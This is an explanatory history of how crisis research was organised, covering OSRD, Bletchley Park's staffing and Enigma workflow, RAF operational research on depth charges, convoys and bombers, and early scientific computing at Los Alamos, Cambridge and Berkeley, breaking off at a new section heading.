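Apollo had one goal and one customer, while OSRD worked on dozens of problems for several branches of the military. In *Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat describe OSRD as many moonshots at once. They think OSRD is a better model than the Manhattan Project for a crisis like the COVID-19 pandemic, which urgently required treatments, tests and ways to limit infection as well as vaccines.

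They are cautious about applying even this model elsewhere. OSRD had an almost unlimited budget, and Bush had direct access to the president. Nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform, which helped persuade scientists to leave their own research. The military decided what it needed, bought the results and used them. With climate change, by contrast, new technology has to suit millions of users and private companies in many countries, and some of them would lose money by adopting it.

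American research has also changed since 1940. OSRD could choose among hundreds of companies and dozens of universities able to do its research. The country now has thousands of such companies and nearly 300 research universities, and several government agencies already fund outside research. Bush's report on postwar science, *Science, The Endless Frontier* (1945), urged caution in applying wartime methods in peacetime.

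Much of what historians know about OSRD comes from the people who ran it, and some of them were promoting their own ideas about science policy, as Gross and Sampat point out. Gross and Sampat also ask whether other crisis research programs have failed and what we could learn from them. Without failed programs to compare with OSRD, it is hard to tell how much of its success came from its contracts and coordination and how much from having so many capable scientists ready to help.

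## How did Bletchley Park take in thousands of staff?

MIT's Radiation Laboratory could recruit physicists who already understood radio waves, but in 1939 hardly anyone in Britain knew how to break a code. The country's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, employed about 130 people that year, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018). It moved its headquarters to Bletchley Park, a country estate northwest of London, and by January 1945 it had 8,955 people. On average, its staff doubled about every ten and a half months over that period.

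Most of the newcomers operated machines, typed, kept indexes and passed on messages, while a small number of codebreakers did the work that nobody knew how to make routine.

### Who arrived

The Women's Royal Naval Service (the Wrens) supplied most of the operators for the codebreaking machines, and the Women's Auxiliary Air Force (WAAF) many of the people who ran the communications equipment. Apart from the 1939 total, these figures come from Christopher Smith's *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (2021).

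| Date | Wrens, mainly codebreaking machines | WAAFs, mainly communications | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | | | about 130 |
| March 1942 | 159 | 162 | |
| December 1942 | 613 | 400 | |
| March 1943 | | | just under 3,800 |
| December 1943 | 1,874 | | |
| Late 1944 | 2,546 | 1,553 | |
| January 1945 | | | 8,955 |

Machines caused much of this growth. The most important was the bombe, which searched for the settings of Enigma, the German military's main cipher machine. Each bombe needed ten operators to run around the clock, so the 200 bombes the agency had acquired by 1945 needed about 2,000 operators. According to *Historical background*, a history of the bombe section, 571 Wrens were working on 49 bombes at the end of 1942. That was more than nine tenths of all the Wrens at the agency.

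The bombes also created work for other staff. As Smith describes, more solved messages required more translators, communications staff and cooks. A commercial firm ran a separate punch-card section for the agency, with about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians.

### Recruitment

The agency found its codebreakers largely through personal contacts. It had traditionally preferred linguists, historians and classicists, but had begun recruiting mathematicians by 1929. One of them, the Cambridge geometer Gordon Welchman, took the agency's short codebreaking course in 1938 and reported for work the day after Britain declared war.

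Welchman then recruited Joan Clarke, a Cambridge student he had supervised in geometry. Clarke arrived in June 1940, joined Alan Turing's team on German naval messages and became its deputy head in 1944 (Churchill College, Cambridge, *Cambridge Alumni for Codebreakers event 2022*, 2022). Recruiting through personal contacts suited a secret agency that couldn't advertise, because Welchman already knew how well Clarke could think. But the agency could easily miss talented people its recruiters had never met.

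Personal contacts could not supply thousands of typists and operators, so the agency turned to the armed forces and the civil service. The forces had a reason to lend people because they wanted the intelligence, and by January 1945 they had provided 5,599 of the staff. A catalog entry from The National Archives shows that in the spring of 1940 the agency was already planning to put one officer, John Tiltman, in charge of recruiting from the services. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow helped with recruitment from the Ministry of Labour, according to *From Bletchley Park to NICE* (Lamont, 2012). By the end, about three quarters of the staff were women.

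### Welchman's plan

When Welchman arrived in September 1939, the agency could not read German military Enigma messages. His first job was to study what was visible without decrypting them, such as the call signs of the sending stations. He realized that if the codebreakers broke Enigma, they would suddenly have far more messages than a few scholars could handle.

That autumn, Welchman drew up a plan for an organization to deal with them. Separate groups would direct the listening stations, register incoming messages, look for the Enigma settings and decode the messages, working in shifts day and night. They would work closely with another section that would translate the results and judge their importance. Edward Travis, the agency's deputy head, backed the plan, and Welchman's part of the organization became known as Hut 6, after the wooden building it occupied.

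The codebreakers had also ordered a machine, the bombe. According to a memo of November 1, 1939, reproduced in *Turing Sources*, a manufacturer was already making parts for the first one. Hut 6 did not exist yet, and the first success against a wartime Enigma setting came about two months later.

Planning the staff cost little, but ordering the bombe meant gambling on a project with a budget of £100,000. An internal history that Smith quotes describes "long and bitter battles" over whether to build the machines in quantity. The codebreakers had some grounds for confidence, because Polish mathematicians had used machines to read Enigma messages before the war and had shared their methods.

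The preparation proved useful within months. *The History of Hut 6*, the section's internal history, records a great increase in traffic in the spring of 1940, when Germany invaded Norway and then France. By October, Hut 6 was working in three shifts and had a group to direct interception and a room for guessing the contents of messages.

### The path of a message

Enigma scrambled each letter with three rotating wheels and a board of plugs that swapped pairs of letters. The sender and receiver had to set up their machines the same way. Each German network had its own setting, called a key, which usually changed every day.

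A German air force message went through these steps:

| Step | What people did | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Radio operators wrote down the Morse code and sent it to Bletchley by teleprinter or motorcycle | Trained operators |
| Registration | Clerks logged the message and cross-indexed its visible details | Routine |
| Guessing the text | Codebreakers guessed what part of the message said | Rare |
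| Running the bombe | Wrens set up the machine and noted where it stopped | Routine after training |
| Completing the key | Staff tested each stop, and codebreakers worked out any missing settings | Partly routine |
| Decryption | Typists set a machine to the key and typed in the coded text | Routine |
| Translation | Linguists in Hut 3 translated the German, repaired gaps and explained its significance | Rare |
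| Indexing | Clerks copied names, units and places onto cards | Mostly routine |
| Dispatch | Duty officers chose who should receive the report, and signals staff sent it | Judgment, then routine |

Like the workers who filled in the Mathematical Tables Project's worksheets, most of these people had to learn only one part of the process. Naval messages took a similar route through Huts 8 and 4.

The hardest step was often guessing a stretch of the original German, called a crib. Weather stations, for example, sent reports with predictable wording. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, and this weakness helped codebreakers see where a crib might fit. Suppose the coded message contains RTEWXTBEKQ and a codebreaker expects the word WETTER, German for "weather".

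| Coded letters | Crib | Could it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| RTEWXT | WETTER | Yes |
| TEWXTB | WETTER | No, because E would become E |
| EWXTBE | WETTER | No, because T would become T |
| WXTBEK | WETTER | No, because three letters would stay the same |
| XTBEKQ | WETTER | Yes |

This check takes no special knowledge, but choosing a good crib requires knowing how each German unit wrote, which codebreakers learned from records of earlier messages. Sale explains in *Virtual Wartime Bletchley Park* that the registration clerks' logs also helped them find "kisses", messages that the Germans had sent both on Enigma and in another cipher that Bletchley could already read. Reading the version in the other cipher gave codebreakers the exact wording of the Enigma message.

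The codebreaker turned the crib into a diagram called a menu, and the Wrens followed it to wire the bombe. Three wheels chosen from five can be arranged in 60 orders, each with 17,576 starting positions, which makes just over a million combinations. The plugboard multiplies that number by about 150 trillion.

For each wheel position, the bombe tested the assumption that one letter in the menu had a particular partner on the plugboard by following the consequences through the crib. If that letter then needed two different partners, the assumption was impossible. The machine stopped only at positions where an assumption might work, which avoided trying every arrangement of plugs. By early 1943 a run took 16 minutes. A standard bombe could test up to three wheel orders in a run, so trying all 60 on one machine took 20 runs, or more than five hours.

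Once the staff had found a key, they could decode every message that used it, so a few hours of expert work could supply the typists with hundreds of messages. They could also easily tell whether a key was right, because only the right one produced German. By 1943 Hut 6 was breaking 20 or more keys a day, according to the Bletchley Park museum's biography of Welchman.

The final steps again required judgment. A decoded message might be full of abbreviations, and its importance might depend on a unit's position a week earlier. The agency also had to protect its secret, so early in the war it disguised many decrypts as reports from spies.

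### The letter to Churchill

By the autumn of 1941, the codebreakers were running out of people to do the routine work. Prime Minister Winston Churchill had visited Bletchley on September 6 (International Churchill Society, 2013). Six weeks later, Turing, Welchman and two colleagues wrote to him without going through the head of the agency, Alastair Denniston.

In *Letter to Winston Churchill*, Turing, Welchman and colleagues (2004) asked for little. The punch-card section had stopped working at night because it was short of staff, which delayed the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day. About twenty untrained clerks would allow it to resume night work. Hut 6 had been unable to decode all its messages from the Middle East since May, and needed about twenty trained typists. In July, the agency had also promised Wrens to test the bombes' results, but they had not come, so people in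 Huts 6 and 8 who had other jobs were doing the tests.

A shortage of about forty clerks and typists was holding up a system that depended on some of the best mathematicians in Britain, and none of the requests was for another mathematician. The four codebreakers thought it was harder to get the attention of officials allocating labor across the whole country because their requests were so small. Secrecy probably made this worse, since few of those officials could know why a particular typist mattered.

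Churchill marked his reply "Action this day" and ordered his chief of staff to give the codebreakers everything they wanted. By November 18 his staff reported that new workers were arriving rapidly, though not all had arrived yet. Stuart Milner-Barry, who had delivered the letter, remembered that the staff shortages eased and the bombes began to arrive faster.

The letter was an appeal for resources, so its writers emphasized what they wanted. They told Churchill that they were well supplied with bombes, but Smith found that as few as six had arrived by late summer and that sections fought over them, so machines were scarce too. Still, the letter is good evidence that the shortage of support staff was an important bottleneck, because it gives specific delays and the number of people needed to end them.

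### The reorganization of 1942

Denniston had overseen rapid growth at Bletchley, but he lost control of it in February 1942. Smith attributes this partly to the staff shortages and partly to the fights over bombes. Travis took over the military work at Bletchley, while Denniston moved to London to run the work on diplomatic and commercial messages.

The reorganization also changed how sections worked together. Hut 3, where linguists translated and assessed the messages from Hut 6, had suffered from "an imbroglio of conflicting jealousies, intrigues and differing opinions", according to one account quoted in *Hut 3*. Eric Jones, an air force officer, took charge of the hut that year. Specialists who studied the patterns of German radio traffic moved to Bletchley, and Hut 6 set up regular contact with a section of Hut 3 that advised it on which messages mattered most.

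Hut 6 did not prepare a training syllabus until 1943, more than three years after it opened. That year it also began asking each bombe site for a daily record of when each job arrived and finished, when the operators cleared the machine, and what had gone wrong. The average time between finishing a job and clearing the machine fell from about half an hour in 1943 to eight minutes in late 1944. *The History of Hut 6* attributes the improvements largely to better communication and to staff now being able to see the delays and change their routines.

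The standard bombes completed 7,012 jobs in May 1943 and 22,120 in January 1945. Hut 6 broke 79 keys in one month of 1941 and 945 in one month of 1944. More staff made these increases possible, along with more bombes, more listening equipment and years of practice. We can't tell from these totals how much each contributed.

### Order, disorder and secrecy

Bletchley Park's staff included civilians and members of several armed services. People in uniform answered both to their own service and to their boss at Bletchley, and the two followed different rules. In a March 1943 memo, Nigel de Grey, the agency's deputy head, joked that anyone who proposed such an organization would be sent to an asylum to rest, but he thought the arrangement had worked.

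The organization theorist Christopher Grey opens *Decoding Organization* (2012) with this memo and describes how parts of Bletchley became much more like a factory between 1940 and 1942. But the university atmosphere did not disappear. In Smith's summary of Grey's findings, codebreakers kept much of their freedom while managers elsewhere borrowed methods from industry. Senior managers had decided that operating communications equipment was so uninteresting that they had to "institute factory methods".

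Historians disagree about whether disorder or regimentation mattered more at Bletchley. Lamont's *What can Bletchley Park teach us about organisations* (2012), a review of Grey's book, draws from it the idea that Bletchley may have succeeded because of its disorder. Smith's *The Hidden History of Bletchley Park* (2015) presents Bletchley as a highly regimented and quite typical wartime institution. Each description fits some of the staff. Freedom probably helped people who had to find a new way into a cipher, but it would have been little use to a Wren wiring a bombe from a diagram. Disorder also caused problems, including the quarrels in Hut 3 and the missing typists.

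Secrecy added to those problems. The agency told staff only what they needed for their own jobs, and Hut 3's translators could not enter Hut 6, where their messages came from. siginthistorian (2022), a blog on the history of signals intelligence, argues that this did not suit the work. A phrase a translator saw every day could be the crib a codebreaker needed. Regular meetings between sections helped, but only a few people attended.

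Some sections kept their own indexes alongside the central one, so several clerks might record the same information, and two related facts could end up in different card drawers. Some of the duplication was useful, because a naval section and an army section needed to look up different things.

The work was exhausting as well as dull for many of the staff. The encyclopedia article *Bletchley Park* describes a three-week shift rotation that ended with 16 hours of work in one day. Some women collapsed and needed long periods of rest. Bombe operators could spend months setting up menus without reading any of the messages they helped to decode. Because the government kept the work secret until 1974, many of them waited almost thirty years to learn its purpose.

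## How did scientists get military commands to act on their findings?

While Bletchley Park gave commanders information about the enemy, other civilian scientists studied the commanders' own forces, and sometimes reported that a weapon or tactic worked much worse than officers believed. This work, called operational research, began in 1939 at the headquarters of the Royal Air Force's (RAF) Fighter Command, where a few scientists helped officers use the new radar network. By March 1945, 200 scientific officers were doing it in RAF commands, according to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). So few people were unlikely to produce more results than the commands could handle, but they had difficulty getting officers to change what they did.

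### Blackett's Circus

In September 1940, the physicist Patrick Blackett assembled a team to help anti-aircraft gunners hit bombers they couldn't see. "Blackett's Circus" included physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and surveyors, but no radio specialists. They spent much of their time at gun sites during night raids, and found that sloping ground and nearby metal huts distorted the gunners' radar readings. Crews then covered the ground around the receivers with mats of wire netting, which acted as a level artificial surface. The Naval Submarine League credits the team's studies with cutting the rounds needed to shoot down a plane from 20,000 to 4,000, though more practice and better equipment probably helped too.

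In March 1941, Blackett became scientific adviser to the head of RAF Coastal Command, which hunted German submarines (U-boats) from the air. That September, he told senior staff at the Admiralty, the navy's headquarters, what scientists in such roles could do for them. The notes from this talk are in the Royal Society's *Scientists at the Operational Level*. According to its archive record, the talk led to Blackett's appointment as the navy's chief adviser on operational research in December.

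According to the notes, signals, track charts and combat reports were too secret to send to the laboratories that designed weapons, so anyone who wanted to analyze them had to work in or near an operations room. Blackett thought simply collecting these records was enormously important, because commanders' staffs often didn't know what their forces were achieving.

Officers also had little training in probability. In Blackett's example, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 percent more efficient than weapon B, but in action A has two successes and B has four. Even if A is 50 percent better and crews use both equally often, B will have at least four of the first six successes about 18 percent of the time, so six successes are too few to justify abandoning A.

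### A place at headquarters

Blackett wanted each section to be part of the command it served. At the RAF's home commands, each section head could go directly to the commander-in-chief. This access partly made up for their low rank. Section heads were usually equivalent in rank to wing commanders, which made them junior to the heads of the staff branches they advised. The scientists almost never gave orders, which probably made officers less likely to see them as rivals.

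The sections did worse work when they were away from the officers making decisions. Fighter Command's section moved briefly to another town in 1943, and the quality of its work soon fell. Coastal Command once decided, at a meeting without its scientists, to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace its depth charge. The Air Ministry history calls this almost certainly a mistake.

Some scientists worked at lower levels of a command, where they helped with daily problems and sent data back to headquarters. Others visited air bases to teach crews how to use new equipment, and a few flew on operations. They served as gatekeepers, explaining combat conditions to weapon designers and telling officers what was technically possible.

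Harold Larnder, who led Coastal Command's section in 1943, wrote rules for its reports. Scientists were to consult officers during an investigation and while drafting the report, then send the draft up with comments from every branch it affected. Inside the command, scientists could be blunt, a freedom Larnder compared to "the one supreme privilege of the court jester of old".

Reports for outsiders had to be more tactful. If scientists found that their own command had been using a device badly and worked out the best way to use it, other commands would hear only about the best way. This made it easier for officers to accept criticism, but it also hid mistakes that other commands might have been making. A report normally needed a covering letter from the air staff before it could leave the command. If the letter didn't support the findings, Larnder thought the section had failed, because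 it had not convinced its own command.

American forces adopted the idea in 1942. The physicist Philip Morse led a group that studied submarine warfare and, according to HistoryNet, joined Admiral Ernest King's staff that June. The US Eighth Air Force sent two lawyers and four scientists to Britain to start its section. The RAF's historians record the view that a lawyer used to working with experts could master a new problem quickly and prepare a case.

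### How deep should a depth charge explode?

Coastal Command's aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, bombs that explode underwater. By August 1941, only about 1 percent of attacks had definitely sunk a U-boat, and another 2.5 percent had probably sunk one.

Crews usually set the charges to explode 100 to 150 feet down. Planners chose that depth because they estimated that a U-boat could dive that far between spotting the aircraft and the explosion, according to Lancaster University. Its account is based largely on a book by C. H. Waddington, who later led the section.

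The physicist E. J. Williams saw that if a U-boat had time to dive that deep, the aircraft's crew no longer knew where it was and would probably miss. If the U-boat was still on the surface, the crew could aim well, but the charge would explode far below it. Experiments suggested that a 250-pound charge could destroy a U-boat only within about 15 to 20 feet.

Williams found that in about 40 percent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. He estimated that such a U-boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer. On that estimate, those attacks offered 87 percent of the possible sinkings, and the existing setting wasted nearly all of them.

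The solution was to make the charges explode near the surface, but the available fuses didn't work at depths shallower than 100 feet, and one that worked at 25 feet did not arrive until July 1942. The section also wanted a more powerful explosive, because the chance of catching a U-boat within the lethal distance rises with the cube of that distance, so a 20 percent increase in distance would raise the chance by about 73 percent (1.2³ = 1.73). But the Admiralty controlled the supply of explosives and gave torpedoes priority over the RAF's depth charges, so Coastal Command did not get the better explosive until April 1942.

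The share of attacks on visible U-boats that sank the target rose from 2 or 3 percent in 1941 to about 40 percent in 1944. HistoryNet says that American attacks instantly became five times as effective when the depth-charge setting was changed from 75 feet to 25. That seems too simple, since in Britain, at least, the improvement took years and also depended on the new explosive and more accurate attacks.

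### Mechanics and flying hours

Coastal Command was short of aircraft, so it asked its scientists how to get more flying out of those it had. The biologist Cecil Gordon supervised the study. Flying more creates more maintenance work, and a squadron reaches its limit when its mechanics always have another plane waiting for them. A squadron with most of its planes ready to fly may therefore be flying too little, even if it seems well run, because those planes give the mechanics nothing to do.

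The section tested this on a squadron of Whitley bombers for five months. The squadron flew whenever the weather allowed, and gradually added flights until at least one plane was always waiting for a mechanic. An observer noted the state of each plane every half hour, and other records showed whether any one trade, such as engine fitters, was holding up the rest.

In three of the five months, the squadron flew 61 percent more per aircraft than its previous best, with little change in how the mechanics worked. The Naval Submarine League says that planned flying and maintenance doubled monthly flying hours. Both figures could be right if the doubling is relative to ordinary months rather than the best one.

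Officers could see the trial's result at one of their own bases. Using the method everywhere required new routines, such as assigning mechanics according to planned flying hours rather than the number of aircraft. Nobody outside the section had operated the system, so the scientists did much of the design work themselves.

### Large and small convoys

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys guarded by warships. According to the Naval Submarine League's review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*, Blackett began by studying how well the escorts protected the convoys, and noticed that the number of ships lost hardly depended on convoy size. Larger convoys therefore lost a smaller share of their ships.

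*Safety in numbers calculating probabilities for convoys* gives figures that show the same pattern. The last column turns them into a share of an example convoy from each group:

| Ships in the convoy | Ships sunk per attacking U-boat | Share of an example convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 1.8 | 18% of 10 ships |
| 15–24 | 0.7 | 3.5% of 20 ships |
| 25–34 | 1.1 | 3.7% of 30 ships |
| 35–44 | 1.1 | 2.8% of 40 ships |
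| 45–54 | 0.9 | 1.8% of 50 ships |
| 55 and over | 1.2 | 2% of 60 ships |

Except among the smallest convoys, the number of ships sunk showed no clear trend as convoy size increased. An attacking U-boat therefore destroyed a much smaller share of a convoy of 60 ships than of a convoy of 30.

Another analyst later explained why larger convoys were not harder to defend. The merchant ships fill an area, while the escorts guard its edge. If two circular convoys of 40 ships merge and keep the same spacing, the area doubles, but the perimeter grows by only about 41 percent. If each convoy had six escorts, the combined 12 would each have about 29 percent less perimeter to guard than before. Nine could guard the merged convoy slightly more closely than before, which would free three for other work.

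The geometry assumes that convoys keep the same shape, and it leaves out some disadvantages of size. A bigger convoy is easier to find, and The Strategist's *Graph of the week* notes that very large ones tended to be slower and to take longer to assemble. Even so, in its data from the Atlantic in 1941 and 1942, losses increased very little as convoy size rose from 20 ships to 65.

Blackett also checked the conclusion by considering how he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic, a test that needs no mathematics. Convoys did get larger, but the study was not the only reason, because the navy was also short of escorts.

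### Bomber Command

In the summer of 1941, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had analysts examine photographs from night raids on Germany. They concluded that only about a quarter of the bombers whose crews claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. Churchill raised this with the head of the RAF, who began efforts to improve navigation. Bomber Command set up its own operational research section that September under Basil Dickins, a government scientist.

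The physicist Freeman Dyson joined the section in 1943, at age 19. Dyson (2006) recalls in *A Failure of Intelligence* that the Germans usually shot down about 5 percent of the bombers on a major raid, and that only about a quarter of crews survived a tour of 30 operations. The command told crews that their chances would improve with experience. Dyson compared new and experienced crews on the same operations and found that experience made no difference.

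The command never accepted this result. Dyson also blames the section, including himself, for not pursuing it. The result suggested that something was killing crews before their skill could help them. German fighters were flying underneath the bombers, where crews couldn't see them, and firing upward. The section learned this too late to act on it.

Dyson and his boss, Reuben Smeed, also wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber, because the gunners rarely saw the fighters that shot them down. Without the turrets, a bomber could fly 50 miles an hour faster, with a crew of five instead of seven. Dickins never pressed the idea on Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command.

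Dyson thinks Dickins was in a much weaker position than Blackett. Blackett was a famous scientist with a secure university job, so he could threaten to resign, and the admirals respected him as a former naval officer. Dickins was a civil servant, and Dyson said in an interview for Web of Stories that he was useless because his career depended on telling Harris what Harris wanted to hear.

The Air Ministry history gives a very different account, in which Dickins could see Harris at any time and remained his adviser throughout Harris's command. Harris wrote that many problems would have been insoluble without the section. The history relies mainly on accounts that the Air Ministry commissioned from the sections, and the sections had reason to emphasize their successes. Dyson, however, was writing 60 years later about conversations between much more senior people.

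The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Dyson's main complaint, in another interview, was that nobody told the command its basic strategy was wrong. Harris could still have valued help with navigation and radar. A scientist with access to a commander can deliver bad news, but may still keep quiet if their career depends on that commander.

### How much credit do the scientists deserve?

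According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Rational Action*, a 2015 book by the historian William Thomas, scientists collected combat data "to improve military leaders' ordinary planning activities." This is less dramatic than stories about operational research, which often feature a clever outsider who corrects foolish officers. An essay on CASTAC, a blog about the anthropology of science, argues that the scientists built on officers' expertise and did not displace it. It quotes a 1953 lecture in which Blackett rejected the idea of a bright scientist telling the experts what to do. Blackett described slow, careful work by people "who have soaked themselves in the atmosphere of an operational command."

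The RAF's own history contains evidence for this view. Submarine-hunting aircraft were black underneath and stood out against the sky. In the spring of 1941, before the section existed, one of Coastal Command's groups asked to paint its planes light blue. Blackett's colleagues, whom people credit with the idea according to the Naval Submarine League, encouraged the experiments and helped turn them into a general policy. Coastal Command's air staff also knew already how important it was to attack U-boats on the surface. And by the time Dyson showed that a radar meant to warn bombers of approaching fighters saved no lives, most crews had switched it off because of its false alarms.

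Still, knowing that surfaced U-boats mattered had not led anyone to change the depth setting. Williams showed how many attacks the old setting wasted, which gave officers a much stronger reason to demand a new fuse. Thomas's argument is a good correction to the legend, but the scientists' measurements often led officers to make specific changes where before they had only a general opinion.

### Findings that nobody used

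Some of these ideas were older than the sections that became famous for them. The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes a mathematical analysis of convoy defense by a reserve officer named Appleyard, an electrical engineer in peacetime. The navy printed the analysis in early 1918 and ignored it. *Some Reflections* recounts its discovery in the Admiralty's vaults after the Second World War. A paper of December 1939 had pointed out that many U-boats were on or near the surface when aircraft attacked, and that attacks on deeply submerged ones would achieve little, but crews went on using the deep settings for more than two years.

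Both papers were right, but someone with authority had to understand each one and trust it enough to act, and a printed report alone is rarely enough for that. Williams made much the same point as the 1939 paper, but he worked at the headquarters of the command that dropped the depth charges, where his colleagues could keep asking for the fuse until it arrived.

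## What changed in laboratories when electronic computers arrived?

Physicists needed no persuading to use electronic computers, whereas operational researchers often had to persuade commanders to use their findings. ENIAC, which the US Army had commissioned during the war, was more than 1,000 times faster than its closest electromechanical competitor, according to Actinide Research Quarterly (2023). At the end of 1945, before ENIAC was fully operational, a team from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, took it over for several weeks.

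Over the next twenty years, computers took over much of the arithmetic in several sciences. People still had to write the programs, prepare the data, get time on a machine and interpret the output. As calculation got faster, these jobs took up a larger share of each project's time.

### Simulating a chain reaction

Physicists at Los Alamos wanted to know how quickly neutrons multiply in a bomb as it begins to explode. A neutron may split a nucleus and release more neutrons, bounce off it, get stuck in it or fly out of the bomb. The physicists could estimate the chance of each outcome, but those chances depended on the neutron's speed and the material around it, and both kept changing. They couldn't find a solvable equation that covered every possible sequence of these events.

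The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann suggested simulating individual neutrons and using random numbers to determine what happened to each one. This is an example of the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a result by simulating many random cases. Suppose a neutron has a 40 percent chance of splitting a nucleus, a 35 percent chance of bouncing and a 25 percent chance of escaping. The computer picks a number from 1 to 100. The nucleus splits if the number is 40 or lower, the neutron bounces if it is 41 to 75, and the neutron escapes if it is higher. If the neutron bounces, the computer works out its new speed and direction and picks another number. After thousands of these picks, the physicists can see how fast the number of neutrons is growing.

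The method needs a lot of calculation because making an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many simulated cases. If physicists used 100 simulated neutrons to estimate that 40 percent chance, they would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 neutrons, they would typically be off by about half a point.

In *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, Haigh, Priestley and Rope reconstruct how the first simulations worked. In March 1947, von Neumann wrote out a plan of 81 steps and noted that either a group of human computers or ENIAC could work from it. Each punched card would describe one neutron at one moment. ENIAC would read the card, simulate what happened next and punch a new card.

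Handling cards was thousands of times slower than electronic calculation, so the team looked for ways to avoid it. In the first plan, the cards also carried random numbers, which somebody would have had to produce in advance. Von Neumann realized that ENIAC could make its own by squaring a number and keeping the middle digits. With four digits, for example, 5731² is 32,844,361, which gives 8443, and squaring 8443 gives the next number. (He proposed using eight or ten digits.) The team also had ENIAC follow a neutron through several events before punching a card.

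ENIAC's first run, in April and May 1948, covered seven problems and produced more than 20,000 cards. Operators had to sort the cards after each pass and make up a new set of 100 for each period of simulated time. The team changed the program to avoid this sorting, and in a second run that autumn ENIAC produced about 100,000 cards in three weeks. Von Neumann had warned that the first batch of results would "take some doing to interpret". Three months after the second run ended, Ulam reported that one of its problems was wrong and would need repeating.

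The historian Peter Galison, whose work Haigh and colleagues build on, argues that these simulations created a kind of research that borrowed from both theory and experiment. Physicists could change one part of a bomb's design, run the reaction again and analyze the events statistically, much as they would analyze laboratory data, without using up scarce uranium. Simulation was even more important for the hydrogen bomb, because no laboratory could produce a controlled fusion reaction to study. But the simulations couldn't reveal errors in the physics they used. The program needed the probability of each kind of collision in each material, which physicists had to get by measuring real neutrons.

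### Mapping a protein

In Cambridge, the chemist John Kendrew needed a computer to work out the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. X-rays passing through a protein crystal produce a pattern of spots called reflections. Each reflection corresponds to a wave, and adding up all the waves at one point gives the density of electrons there. Repeating the sum at many points produces a three-dimensional map of the molecule.

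Kendrew's detailed map of myoglobin used 9,600 reflections. If such a map had 100,000 points, computing it directly would require calculating 960 million terms. A person who calculated one term every ten seconds would need more than 1,300 working years. Crystallographers knew shortcuts, but even if these cut the work a hundredfold, it would still take 13 years.

Cambridge's first electronic computer, EDSAC, began running in 1949, and by 1952 Kendrew and a colleague, John Bennett, had published a way to do these sums on it, according to History of Information. Yet the first map of myoglobin was not ready until 1957. The brightness of a reflection gives the height of its wave but not its phase, which is how far the wave is shifted compared with the others. A faster computer would not have supplied the missing phases. In 1953, Kendrew's colleague Max Perutz showed that attaching mercury atoms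 to a protein changes the reflections enough to work them out.

Strandberg, Dickerson and Rossmann (2009), in *50 Years of Protein Structure Analysis*, describe the work from their own time in the laboratory. Myoglobin went through two stages (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter):

| | First map, 1957 | Detailed map, 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 6 angstroms | 2 angstroms |
| Reflections from each type of crystal | About 400 | About 9,600 |
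| Finding the phases | By hand, with ruler and compass | About 10 hours on EDSAC 2 |
| Calculating the map | About 70 minutes on EDSAC | 12 hours on EDSAC 2 |

Seeing details a third of the size takes roughly 27 times as many reflections, because the resolution has to improve in all three dimensions. The first map showed only thick rods. The second confirmed that the rods were helices and showed many of the chemical groups attached to them.

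People still did much of the data handling. Technicians measured thousands of spots on photographs, and typists punched the results onto paper tape. EDSAC 2's memory was too small to sort the data from five types of crystal, so Dickerson and Strandberg pinned strips of tape to a bulletin board, put them in order by hand and carried the board to and from the computing center.

Kendrew said in *Protein Crystallography and Computing* that if the computer had arrived ten years later, so would the structures. This is probably true of the detailed map, but the first map was a much smaller job. With 400 reflections and perhaps 10,000 points, it would have taken one person about six years at the same pace, so an office of 50 human computers could have done it in six or seven weeks.

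### A million photographs a year

Luis Alvarez's physics group at Berkeley studied short-lived particles with bubble chambers, tanks of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. The group's 72-inch chamber started up in March 1959 and could produce about a million photographs a year, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*.

Scanners first searched photographs of particle tracks for interesting events. Operators then used a machine to record the position of each track, and a computer reconstructed the tracks in three dimensions and calculated the particles' momentum. Scanning required a practiced eye but no physics degree, and most of the scanners were women. *The Cavendish Computors* (Allan, 2022) notes that Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory also hired scanners, often women.

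Alvarez had anticipated much of this work. *Recent Developments in Particle Physics* (Alvarez, 1969) describes a 1955 proposal that called for measuring machines and computer analysis as well as the large chamber. The first measuring machine, nicknamed the Franckenstein after Jack Franck, one of its designers, was working reliably by 1957. When the machine was almost ready, the group had no program to handle its data, so the physicist Frank Solmitz wrote one.

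Solmitz's program calculated the momentum and direction of each track, with some error. A physicist then had to adjust the numbers by hand until they satisfied the laws of conservation of energy and momentum. Even an experienced physicist could do only a few of these problems a day, so several members of the group set out to write another program, called GUTS, to do them automatically.

A respected visitor saw the pile of unanalyzed printouts and called the work on the program a "foolish deployment of our forces". The visitor said the group would have some important results in a month or two if the programmers went back to solving problems by hand. Alvarez replied that the group would get much more physics done over the following years if they finished the program.

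The group's later output supports Alvarez. A physicist solving four problems a day would finish about 1,000 a year, while by the late 1960s the group was measuring about 1.5 million events a year with only a modest increase in staff. The visitor may well have been right about the first month or two, though, and a group expecting only one batch of photographs might have done better to follow the advice.

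Once programs could analyze events quickly, the bottleneck was reading the pictures, because people still had to find each event and guide a machine along its tracks. The Spiral Reader, the group's most successful measuring machine, sped this up. The idea dated from 1956, but two versions failed before Jack Lloyd suggested in 1963 that a small computer could control the machine. The Spiral Reader and a near-identical twin later measured 1.25 million events in one year.

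Another program searched the results and printed hundreds of graphs in documents three inches thick. Physicists no longer had to plot the graphs by hand, but they had far more of them to judge. If one graph in a hundred has a convincing peak by chance, a printout of 500 graphs will contain about five false discoveries.

### Programmers and shared machines

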